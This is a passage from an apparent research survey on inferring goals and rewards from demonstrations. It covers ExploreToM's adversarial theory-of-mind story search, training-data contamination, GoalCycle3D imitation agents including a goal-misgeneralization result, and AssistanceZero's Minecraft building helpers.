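Testing both observers on a mixture of ordinary and reversed demonstrators would fix this. If the mixture is equal and nothing distinguishes the two kinds, neither observer can average more than 50%, so the adversary gains nothing by reversing demonstrators. In small gridworlds, an exact Bayesian observer could be the reference, because no observer can average a higher score on the same mixture. Larger environments would need a trained reference, whose mistakes could hide some of the tested observer's weaknesses.

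The designers would still have to choose the mixture of ordinary and reversed demonstrators. If 1% are reversed and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the best possible observer treats all of them as ordinary and gets that 1% wrong. If 60% are reversed, the best observer treats all of them as reversed. Demonstrations can't show which mixture is realistic, so this choice is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann proved unavoidable.

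## ExploreToM: searching for stories that language models misread

An automatic search for cases that an observer misreads exists for beliefs but not for goals. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that composes short stories about people moving objects around, tests a language model on who believes what, and extends the stories that the model gets wrong. The program tests belief tracking in text, not reward inference, because the characters act without goals and none of the questions are about what anyone wants. It is still a useful example because researchers have run the search against real models and tested whether training on its stories transfers.

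### Answers known by construction

An ExploreToM story is a list of actions. People can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, change its state (by salting an apple, for example), tell someone a fact, or chat about a topic. The program records what is true, what each person believes, and what each person thinks the others believe. Hand-written rules update these records after every action. When someone moves an object, everyone in the room learns its new location and knows that the others there have learned it too, while anyone outside keeps the old belief. Two modifiers make exceptions to these rules by letting a person watch an action in secret or be distracted and miss it.

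Suppose Ana and Ben are in a kitchen with a cake in a box. Ben leaves, and Ana moves the cake to the fridge.

| Question | Ben doesn't see the move | Ben secretly sees the move |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the cake? | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where will Ben look for it? | Box | Fridge |
| Where does Ana think Ben will look? | Box | Box |

The program reads the answers from its records without using a language model. Sclar and colleagues answered 100 questions about 12 of these bare stories and agreed with the program on 99%. A language model can also rewrite a story as natural prose, and a second check looks for changes in any character's beliefs. Agreement on the rewritten stories was only 89%, so Sclar and colleagues use the bare ones for testing.

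Random stories are often too easy to be a good test of belief tracking. Among those with two to four people and two to four object movements, only 13% to 32% contained a question whose answer depended on whose beliefs it asked about.

### Steering the search towards errors

A* search, a standard method for finding cheap paths, always explores the option with the lowest f = g + h next. Normally, g is the cost so far and h estimates the remaining cost. In ExploreToM, g is the share of questions about the unfinished story that the target model answers correctly, so a low cost means a hard story. The other term keeps the story within conditions that the researcher sets, such as the number of people:

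h = 0.1 × (share of 50 random continuations that miss the conditions)

For example, if the model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 30 of the 50 continuations meet the conditions, f is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.44. The program would extend that story before one with 50% accuracy whose continuations all meet the conditions. The program adds three actions at a time and evaluates up to 50 partial stories per search. This search isn't guaranteed to find the optimal path, as A* usually is, because accuracy can rise or fall as a story grows and the program tries only some of the continuations.

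Much of this would also work for goals. The right answers are known because the generator sets the goals, and a search could look for rooms and objects that mislead the observer. The score would have to change, however. ExploreToM can minimise accuracy alone because its rules give every question an answer, but a search over goals would also need a reference observer to rule out unsolvable stories. ExploreToM would also need a planner to choose actions that fit the goals. At present, a language model invents the characters' goals only when it rewrites the story, after the search has chosen their actions.

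### What the search found

Sclar and colleagues ran the search against three models in 18 settings with different sets of actions. On questions about one person's beliefs, GPT-4o scored between 9% and 77%, with an average of 38% over all settings, and Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0% and 75%, with an average of 30%. The paper's headline figures of 9% and 0% are each model's score in its worst setting.

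Selecting the hardest stories also selects for bad luck. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and each story has five questions. Among 50 stories, there is a 79% chance that the model gets at most one answer right on at least one of them, even if all the stories are equally hard. Testing the stories on other models is a partial check, because one model's unlucky answers shouldn't affect another's. The scores below cover questions about both one person's beliefs and beliefs about beliefs:

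| Stories found against | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Each model did worst on the stories found by searching against it, by 2 to 13 points. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the stories remain hard for other models, but they give no accuracy on plain random stories, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the search. They compare the A* search only with a simpler method that generates many stories and keeps the hardest. With the same budget, A* found stories that were just 2 points harder for Llama, though slightly shorter.

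GPT-4o scored 37% on questions that everyone in the story would answer the same way, compared with 58% on questions whose answers depend on the person. Many of its errors therefore came from losing track of the objects rather than from confusing one person's beliefs with another's, a weakness that the search wasn't designed to find. A search for goal-inference failures could similarly find mazes that the observer can't read.

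### Training on the stories

Sclar and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 questions about ExploreToM stories and tested it on five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| OpenToM (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The two large gains are on the benchmarks most like the training data. Scripts produce both ToMi and Hi-ToM, and ToMi's only actions (entering, leaving and moving an object to a container) are all in ExploreToM. By the standard used here, ToMi is closer to a narrow part of the training family than to a held-out family. Hi-ToM's questions involve more deeply nested beliefs, but a model can answer nearly all of them with the shortcut Zhong and colleagues found. Gains were small on BigToM and OpenToM, whose stories come from language models. There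 was no gain on FANToM, which uses long conversations. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to length, since FANToM's texts can exceed 1,000 tokens (word pieces) and their training examples had at most 300.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, provide the scores needed for a transfer gap. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 900 examples from one benchmark at a time, then tested it on all of them:

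| Trained on | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | FANToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 44.4% | 27.0% | 59.2% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 37.1% | 14.5% | 60.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 82.9% | 18.5% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 41.7% | 91.5% | 59.9% |

The model trained on ExploreToM had a transfer gap of 46 points on Hi-ToM and 77 on FANToM, and did worse on both than with no training. Even training on all three benchmarks together left the OpenToM score at 59.4%.

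Zhong and colleagues also saw Hi-ToM scores fall after training on ExploreToM, so the 29-point gain in the original paper isn't a reliable effect of training on these stories. Sclar and colleagues used almost 90 times as many examples as Sarangi and Salam. They also included bare stories, whose wording is closer to Hi-ToM's, while Sarangi and Salam used only rewritten ones. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

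After training on Hi-ToM questions with one to three levels of nested belief, Sarangi and Salam's model also did better on harder questions, scoring 73% on the first level and 94% on the fourth, which it had never seen. This pattern would be surprising if the model worked through each person's beliefs in turn, but Zhong and colleagues' shortcut shows it too, since it is most accurate on the most deeply nested questions.

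An adversarial generator can create a new shortcut while removing another. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* that the right answer is "yes" for 22% of the questions in ExploreToM's published stories and "no" for only 4%. Always answering "yes" would therefore be right on 85% of the yes-or-no questions. The search itself may have caused this imbalance, because if the target model tends to answer "no", the stories it gets wrong will tend to be those where the answer is "yes".

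Lu and colleagues left those questions out of training, and a model with only 0.5 billion parameters still rose from 61% to 93% on the bare ExploreToM stories, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. The small model's written reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, which suggests that it had learned a compact rule for this kind of story. Training also helped on related stories. After training on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 81% on ToMi, which wasn't in the mixture. These results suggest that the models learned to follow people and objects through scripted stories, with little benefit for other kinds of text.

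### Later models and a later generator

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted ExploreToM to test newer models than those Sclar and colleagues tested in 2024, but didn't rerun the search. They used 440 tasks involving false beliefs, and a model passed a task only if it answered every question about the story correctly. GPT-5 passed 77% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84%. These scores are far higher than those from 2024, but the models were better and the stories weren't found by a search, so the scores don't show how the newer models would do if the search were run on them.

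Slater and colleagues also reversed the task by giving each model a set of beliefs to bring about. The model had to move people and objects until the characters held those beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of the false-belief tasks, better than the human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 34% and was the worst of the four models at producing beliefs, although it was the best at answering questions about them.

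*OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer generator that replaces A* with reinforcement learning. To save time, it rewards stories that small networks rate as complex, instead of stories that a target model gets wrong, so the stories may look difficult without being so. The paper reports that a model trained on them scored 76% on FANToM, against 0.2% for the one trained on ExploreToM. However, Llama 3.1 8B without this extra training scores 66% in the *OSCToM* evaluation and 0.3% in the original one, so the two papers must score the benchmark differently, and the fair comparison is 76% against 66%.

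### Asking language models for a goal

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, come closer to reward inference. They give a language model the rules of a small world (for example, one where an agent stacks blocks or delivers packages), a list of possible goals, and some of the agent's actions. The model names the most likely goal, or several if they tie, and its answer is correct if it includes the true one. They compare the model with a symbolic method that works out which actions each goal requires and counts how many of them have occurred.

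| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of the actions | Accuracy with all the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing the whole plan, so its answers must have depended heavily on its prior. It did use some of the evidence, because it named fewer goals as it saw more actions, and the share that were correct rose from 16% to 32%. The scores with few actions are inflated for models that hedge by naming several goals. At that stage, GPT-5.4 named 4.6 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the symbolic method. The prompt also asked for scores before any explanation, which may have held some models back.

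These tests use an existing public benchmark and don't search for failures. Another option is to combine a language model with explicit inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports that this beats GPT-4 alone at inferring what a person is looking for in an apartment.

### When nobody knows what the model has read

Researchers generated all of ToMnet's training data, so they could be sure which families were held out. But a pretrained language model was trained on a large part of the internet, which contains decades of writing about false-belief experiments. ExploreToM's own code and stories have been online since December 2024, so any later model's training data may include them.

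Removing copies of the test questions from the training text isn't enough. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the open training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP. All the standard filters combined removed fewer than 1% of these duplicates.

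They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, but didn't rise on a related set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 was close to chance on the puzzles, so they are a weak control. When such duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, close to the natural rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 or 11 points.

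Generating new test problems prevents a model from reciting remembered answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that leading models were much worse at reconstructing missing answer options in newly generated problems than in published ones. But scores still rose on the unseen half of MuSR, which was in effect a new sample from a familiar source. New ExploreToM stories have the same limitation if a model has already learned from old ones. Searching against the current model helps find its remaining errors, but only among stories that the same action rules can produce.

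Checks for memorisation have a similar limitation. *MuSeToM* (2026), which builds on BigToM and OpenToM, asked models to produce examples from those benchmarks or to continue a story from its first sentence. It found no direct sign of contamination but doesn't rule contamination out. A model could have learned the pattern that the stories share without being able to recall any of them.

Researchers can search open training data for material related to a test family. For closed models, a tester could write new rules after training that make the familiar pattern give the wrong answer. For example, a story could state that everyone in the building watches the kitchen on a screen. Ben would then know that the cake is in the fridge, but a model that had only learned that people who leave a room keep their old beliefs would still answer "box".

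## GoalCycle3D: training with scripted experts and testing with human ones

An agent that learns from scratch in a simulator has encountered only the demonstrators its designers put there, whereas nobody can be sure what a language model's training data contained. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained such agents at DeepMind with scripted experts and tested them with recordings of a human player. The agents coped well with the change. However, the human player made few mistakes, and the agents also copied experts that were wrong, so it's doubtful that they had learned to infer goals.

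### A hidden order

GoalCycle3D is a simulated landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, a program picks a random cyclic order for the spheres. The agent earns +1 for each sphere it visits in that order or its exact reverse, and −1 for each incorrect one. The first sphere always counts as correct. After a mistake, scoring continues as if the agent had just entered its first sphere.

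With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, and two of them earn points, so the chance of guessing a right one is 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five. An expert player in the same world knows the order and follows it. In training, the expert is a scripted bot.

The order determines the reward function, so an agent that works out the order by watching the expert has apparently solved a small reward inference problem. Unlike most observers in the earlier experiments, the agent never states an answer, so researchers have to judge what it inferred from where it goes. It senses its surroundings with simulated laser range-finding and doesn't receive the expert's actions. It does receive its own latest reward, which matters when the expert is wrong.

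### Learning to watch and remember

Bhoopchand and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for its own visits to spheres, never for staying near the expert. An agent trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether. To get one that learned from the expert in complex worlds, they needed four things besides the expert itself:

- Memory: a recurrent network carries information from one step to the next.
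- An attention loss: during training, the agent also has to predict where the expert is relative to itself. Without this, it treated the expert as background noise and scored zero.
- Expert dropout: the expert disappears and reappears at random. At each step its visibility flips with a small probability, initially 20 in 1,800, or about 20 times per episode. An agent that only follows earns nothing while the expert is gone, so it pays to remember.
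- Automatic domain randomisation: training starts in small, nearly empty worlds. The program widens the range of a setting, such as world size or the density of obstacles, when the agent learns well from the expert at the edge of the range, and narrows it when the agent does badly.

Domain randomisation also kept the agent dependent on the expert. Without it, agents in small, empty worlds with four spheres first learned to follow the expert, then to remember its order, and finally to find a correct order themselves by trying different ones and using their own rewards. They then completed that order more efficiently than the expert. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues deliberately avoided this last phase by keeping the worlds hard enough that watching the expert remained worthwhile (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022, the preprint of the study). Copying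 the expert was therefore a reliable rule throughout training.

### Measuring what the expert contributes

The cultural transmission metric compares the agent's scores with and without the expert:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's score. A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, for the first half only, and not at all. An agent that ignores the expert gets a CT near 0, even if it solves the task perfectly by itself. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has A_full = E and A_half = E/2, so its CT is ½ + ¼ = 0.75. One that follows and remembers perfectly gets 1.

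Suppose an agent scores nothing alone, but earns points at a fraction f of the expert's rate while following and a fraction r of the expert's rate after the expert leaves. Then A_full is fE, A_half is (f + r)E/2, and CT is (3f + r)/4. Following therefore counts three times as much as remembering. A CT of 0.75 could mean perfect following with no memory, or 75% of the expert's rate in both phases. The preprint acknowledges this ambiguity and tests recall separately.

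### Two equally good orders

The metric does not rule out another explanation, that the mere presence of an expert prompts the agent to do something it already knows, without the expert conveying any information. Researchers who study imitation in animals have a standard control for this: they use a task with two equally good solutions and show each animal only one. GoalCycle3D provides two such solutions in every episode because the order and its reverse earn the same reward.

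Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with scripted experts. Every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. An agent that got the order from somewhere else would have matched the expert's direction only about half the time, so the agent must have got the order from the demonstration.

The control doesn't show whether the agent copied the expert's route or inferred the reward function. An agent that copied the route would match the expert's direction every time, but one that inferred the reward function might do so too, because both directions earn the same reward and it would gain nothing by turning round.

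### A recorded human

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested the agent with "human proxies", which were recordings of a human player, because testing with live people throughout training would have been impractical. The main run lasted more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour. A team member who knew the correct order played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded route as the expert. They turned off collisions so that the agent couldn't knock the expert off its route.

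The human recordings form a held-out family of demonstrators, while the goals are mostly familiar. The test worlds are hand-picked but come from the same generator as the training worlds, with different random seeds. Games with four spheres are one exception, because the best agents never trained on them, according to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*. The team used only training measures to choose which version of the agent to analyse. However, it tracked scores with the human recordings during training and used those scores to compare designs, so the recordings may have influenced the design.

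In empty worlds with four spheres, the agent reached a CT of 0.85 with the human expert. If it scored nothing alone, this could mean that it followed perfectly and recalled 40%, or that it managed 85% at both. CT was lower with five spheres. Published accounts differ on whether the empty test worlds were 20 or 32 metres across, so it's unclear whether the agent was also tested in a larger world than any in training.

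A recall test used the four-sphere worlds with either a bot or the recorded human as the expert. The expert stayed for 900 steps, and the agent then continued alone for nine more 900-step periods. The agent trained with dropout kept scoring well for several periods after either expert left, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained without dropout couldn't continue alone. This is the study's best evidence of transfer from scripted to human demonstrators, because only the expert changes while the worlds stay the same. It doesn't measure the transfer gap, since no agent was trained on human recordings.

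The test covers human movement more than human error, because the player was given the correct order of the spheres. A player who had to guess would have started with a wrong order in two out of three games with four spheres, and in eleven out of twelve with five. The player took a few seconds to get oriented and didn't repeat exactly the same route on each cycle, but otherwise moved purposefully and almost optimally.

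All the recordings came from one person, so they can't show how much the result varies between people. A recording also can't wait for an agent that falls behind, as the live partners could in tests of the building assistant AssistanceZero.

### Where the skill holds and where it breaks

The preprint reports broader tests with scripted experts, which leave halfway through the episode:

| Test condition | While the expert is present | After it leaves |
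|---|---|---|
| Five spheres, any shape of route | Follows | Remembers |
| Four spheres, or six with a route that never crosses itself | Follows | Remembers well |
| Six spheres, with a route that crosses itself many times | Follows | Remembers poorly |
| Ground and obstacles both harder than in training | Follows almost perfectly | Fails to remember |
| Up to 30% noise in the expert's movements | Follows | Remembers |
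| 50% noise | Follows | Recall fails |

The agent's memory fails before its ability to follow an expert does. One likely reason is that a full cycle takes more steps in a larger world, so the agent has to remember information for longer. Most of these tests only extend the parameter ranges of the training generator. For example, worlds were 20 to 26 metres across in training and up to 31 metres in the tests.

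The noise test is different because the experts never moved randomly in training. In the biased gridworlds, random mistakes did far more damage to planners trained on optimal demonstrators. Noise probably does less harm in GoalCycle3D because only the order of the spheres matters. A bot that wobbles between spheres still usually visits them in the right order.

### Experts that are wrong

Consistent mistakes are a harder test. When a bot demonstrated an incorrect order and then left, the agent kept repeating that order. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the same agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order and never left. The agent kept following it and collecting penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually score 0 or 1.

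Some misleading demonstrators would make the correct order impossible to infer, but this one wouldn't, because the agent receives its own rewards. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert visits the spheres in the order A, C, E, B, D. Ignoring direction, there are 12 possible orders. The penalty for moving from A to C rules out the six in which those spheres are neighbours. The penalty at E leaves two orders, and the penalty at B leaves only the correct order. An agent that understood the rules could work out the correct order after these three penalties.

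The agent had no reason to learn this in training, because the expert was never wrong and any penalty meant that the agent had made a mistake. The agents that learned to experiment in small worlds might have recovered from a bad demonstration, but Bhoopchand and colleagues don't report testing whether they could.

One neuron in the agent's memory became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. A penalty weakened this activity when the agent was alone, but not when an expert was present. The agent may therefore have discounted its own rewards when the expert was there, although the evidence comes from a few example episodes.

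Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to copy. A similar remedy worked in the platform game with the coin. The companion page to *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went to it wherever it was. Both remedies require the designers to know which regularity in training to break.

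### Route, order or reward

After watching an expert, the agent might remember the expert's route through the landscape, the order of the spheres, or which order earns points. These make different predictions:

| Situation | Remembers the route | Remembers the order shown | Learns which order earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct expert leaves | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The spheres move when the expert leaves | Goes to the old places | Succeeds | Succeeds |
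| The expert shows a wrong order | Repeats it | Repeats it | Corrects it after penalties |

Bhoopchand and colleagues say they can't distinguish a memory of the route from a memory of the order, and they propose moving the spheres to tell the two apart. The object swap in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark serves the same purpose.

The anti-expert result counts against the last column, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to infer the expert's goal. The agent may have correctly inferred the anti-expert's apparent goal, which was to visit the spheres in a wrong order, and then mistakenly adopted it as its own. In training, the expert's goal and the agent's never differed, because the expert always followed the order that earned the agent points.

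*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the learned goal as "follow the red agent", where the red agent is the expert. That is slightly too narrow, since the agent also repeats the demonstration after the expert has gone. Imitation is a better description, and it explains all the published results without assuming that the agent infers what the expert wants.

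A better test of reward inference would show the agent an expert that fails to reach its goal. For example, after sphere B the expert might repeatedly head for C, meet a barrier that blocks only the expert, and go on to D. An agent that had inferred the expert's goal should visit C when its own path is clear, while one that had memorised the expert's visits would go straight from B to D. Human demonstrators often fail like this, but the recorded player rarely or never did.

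### Scripted and human demonstrations of the same tasks

GoalCycle3D suggests that replacing a bot with a competent human does little harm. But results from robot imitation show that the source of demonstrations can matter a great deal, even when all of them succeed. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) used either synthetic or human demonstrations to train a model, π0.5, to control a simulated robot arm. The model had already learned from other data to turn camera images and instructions into movements.

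A scripted controller that knew the exact positions of the objects produced the synthetic demonstrations, and a language model adjusted its settings when it failed. The human demonstrations came from people operating the arm remotely. Kingetsu and colleagues used 50 successful demonstrations per task from each source, with the same model and training budget, and took the starting positions from the same distribution. They then measured how often the trained model completed tasks that tested its handling of spatial relations, object identity or different goals:

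| Training | Spatial relations | Object identity | Different goals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic demonstrations | 55.3% | 69.8% | 45.1% | 56.7% |
| Human demonstrations | 97.8% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Synthetic demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 98.6% | 93.3% | 96.0% |

The two sources clearly differed in how the arm moved. On the spatial tasks, the scripted controller pushed its commands to their limits in 15.8% of frames, compared with 2.7% for people, and its movements were jerkier. Movements within each task were about equally varied in both sources, so a lack of variety probably wasn't the cause.

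Kingetsu and colleagues then limited the controller's speed and rotation to human levels and generated the data again. Commands no longer reached their limits, and the original π0.5 model now predicted the synthetic movements slightly better than the human ones. But success on the spatial tasks rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, closing 4.9 points of a 42.5-point gap. The shape of the movements or the way the controller grasped objects might explain some of the remaining gap, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

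These results show that a model can learn very different things from two sets of demonstrations, even when both achieve the same goals and have similar variety. They don't measure reward inference, because the model learned to perform tasks and nobody tested whether it could interpret a person's behaviour. Differences in movement may also matter less in GoalCycle3D, where an agent needs only the order of the spheres, than for a robot that has to grasp objects.

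Reinforcement learning on task success nearly eliminated the difference in success between the two sources, but it made the arm's movements more human-like in only some respects. On the spatial tasks, the arm's paths became more direct, closing 41% of the gap with human paths. But its vertical movements became less human-like, and it still pushed its commands to their limits far more often than people did. Keeping commands short of their limits, as people mostly do, was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

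## AssistanceZero: human-built goals and human partners

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a helper with live partners, who could correct its mistakes or be delayed by them, whereas the recorded player in GoalCycle3D followed the same route whatever the agent did. The helper joins a person building a house in a simulated version of Minecraft and has to work out what the house should look like from the person's actions. People designed all the houses, but the training and test houses came from the same collection.

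### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and a helper, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state is s, the person's and helper's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ specifies the goal, which only the person knows. To maximise this reward, the helper has to infer θ by observing the person while also acting itself.

After each action the person takes, the helper should update its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, as the ideal observer in Supervised Reward Inference does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that this update depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done with other goals. Suppose someone leaves a gap in a wall. If they always lay blocks from left to right, the gap is probably a window, but if they lay them in any order, the gap is only weak evidence of one.

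### Houses and rewards

The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. The person sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint, but the helper can't see it. The reward for each step is the reduction in d(s, θ), the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current structure into the goal. The reward is 1 for placing a correct block and −1 for placing an incorrect one.

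The houses come from CraftAssist, a dataset that other researchers collected by asking people to build any house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger houses to fit the grid. Their code, released as *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, draws training and test houses from separate subsets of the same dataset.

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has over 10⁴⁰⁰. But that number counts every possible arrangement of blocks, most of which nobody would build. Real houses have floors, walls and roofs, so a helper can guess a lot about an unfinished one.

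### Predicting the house and the person

The helper's neural network reads the history of both players' actions and has four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each position in the goal house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- the probability with which the helper should choose each of its own actions
- the total reward it can expect from the current state

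During training, the simulator provides the correct goal house, and the network learns to predict it. The helper then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go and chess program AlphaZero also uses. It simulates many short sequences of future actions. In these simulations, it chooses promising actions for itself, draws the person's actions from its predictions, and averages the reward over the houses it predicts as possible goals.

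For example, if the network gives an empty position a 70% chance of needing stone and a 30% chance of staying empty, placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance of stone is only 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the helper should work elsewhere until it learns more.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns actions directly from rewards. The simulated partner completed 70.8% of the house alone, using 200 place and break actions. With the best PPO helper, the two completed 74.1% and the partner used 191 actions. With AssistanceZero, they completed 79.8% and the partner used 158. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for PPO. Adding a goal-prediction task to PPO's training didn't improve on its best result. Turning off AssistanceZero's search at test time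 made no difference, so the search mattered only for training the network.

### Eight simulated people

To create training partners, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as helper. They then built eight human models of three kinds:

- Two reward-based models, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, learned to build houses from the reward alone. The PPO model is approximately Boltzmann-rational.
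- Three behaviour cloning (BC) models imitate the recordings of people building alone, building with a helper, or both combined.
- Three piKL models add tree search to the BC models, so they pursue the reward while staying close to human behaviour.

The table shows how much of a house each model built alone and its average loss when predicting people's actions (lower is better):

| Human model | Built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | Loss, person alone | Loss, person with helper |
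|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% | – | – |
| PPO | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 12.23 | 12.24 |
| AlphaZero | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6.85 | 6.52 |
| BC, alone | 8% | 13% | 30% | 58% | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| BC, with helper | 10% | 18% | 40% | 71% | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| BC, combined | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| piKL, alone | 25% | 40% | 66% | 82% | 2.18 | 2.37 |
| piKL, with helper | 26% | 42% | 74% | 92% | 2.25 | 2.29 |
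| piKL, combined | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% | 1.98 | 2.20 |

With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a 15% probability to the action the person took. The PPO model's loss of 12.23 corresponds to about 5 in a million, which is worse than choosing at random among the game's 20,000 or so actions. The BC models predict individual actions best but build too slowly, probably because their small errors accumulate. The piKL models predict slightly less well but build at nearly the same pace as people.

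One setting controls how closely piKL follows the BC model. Raising it from 10 to 50 reduced how much of a house the combined model built in five minutes from 60% to 36%, but also lowered its loss on people building alone from 2.28 to 1.91. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise. They also removed parts of the combined BC model one at a time. Its loss rose from 1.89 to 2.13 without memory, 2.40 without its previous action as an input, 2.41 without random swaps of block types in training, and 2.56 without dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting.

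### Training with one model and testing with another

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a helper with each of the eight models and tested each helper with all eight, over 100 houses per pair. *AssistanceZero* has the most complete transfer table for demonstrators of the cases discussed so far. The numbers below are the partner's average count of place and break actions, so lower is better if the house is equally complete. Each column after "No helper" is labeled with the model the helper trained with.

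| Partner in the test | No helper | PPO | AlphaZero | BC, alone | BC, with helper | BC, combined | piKL, alone | piKL, with helper | piKL, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 389 | 401 | 434 | 537 | 507 | 529 | 444 | 429 | 450 |
| AlphaZero | 519 | 368 | 346 | 462 | 358 | 357 | 319 | 316 | 352 |
| BC, alone | 175 | 184 | 172 | 167 | 163 | 161 | 170 | 156 | 158 |
| BC, with helper | 191 | 187 | 186 | 168 | 156 | 159 | 177 | 156 | 168 |
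| BC, combined | 200 | 191 | 192 | 164 | 163 | 166 | 171 | 166 | 159 |
| piKL, alone | 237 | 229 | 209 | 200 | 192 | 199 | 181 | 183 | 182 |
| piKL, with helper | 246 | 225 | 218 | 214 | 187 | 213 | 182 | 169 | 182 |
| piKL, combined | 250 | 230 | 215 | 208 | 204 | 204 | 192 | 187 | 183 |

The PPO and AlphaZero partners completed 98% to 100% of the house in every case. The other partners completed these percentages:

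| Partner in the test | No helper | PPO | AlphaZero | BC, alone | BC, with helper | BC, combined | piKL, alone | piKL, with helper | piKL, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, alone | 59 | 61 | 56 | 75 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 66 | 70 |
| BC, with helper | 71 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 76 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| BC, combined | 71 | 71 | 70 | 75 | 79 | 80 | 76 | 78 | 78 |
| piKL, alone | 82 | 85 | 77 | 83 | 80 | 84 | 87 | 84 | 85 |
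| piKL, with helper | 92 | 93 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 94 |
| piKL, combined | 91 | 93 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 92 | 92 | 94 | 91 |

The six partners modelled on human recordings averaged 217 actions alone and 170 with a helper trained on the same model. They averaged 208 with the helper trained on PPO and 199 with the one trained on AlphaZero. The transfer gaps are about 37 and 28 actions, so these helpers lost roughly 80% and 60% of the benefit. Helpers trained on the combined piKL model had almost no gap, as partners averaged 172 actions with them.

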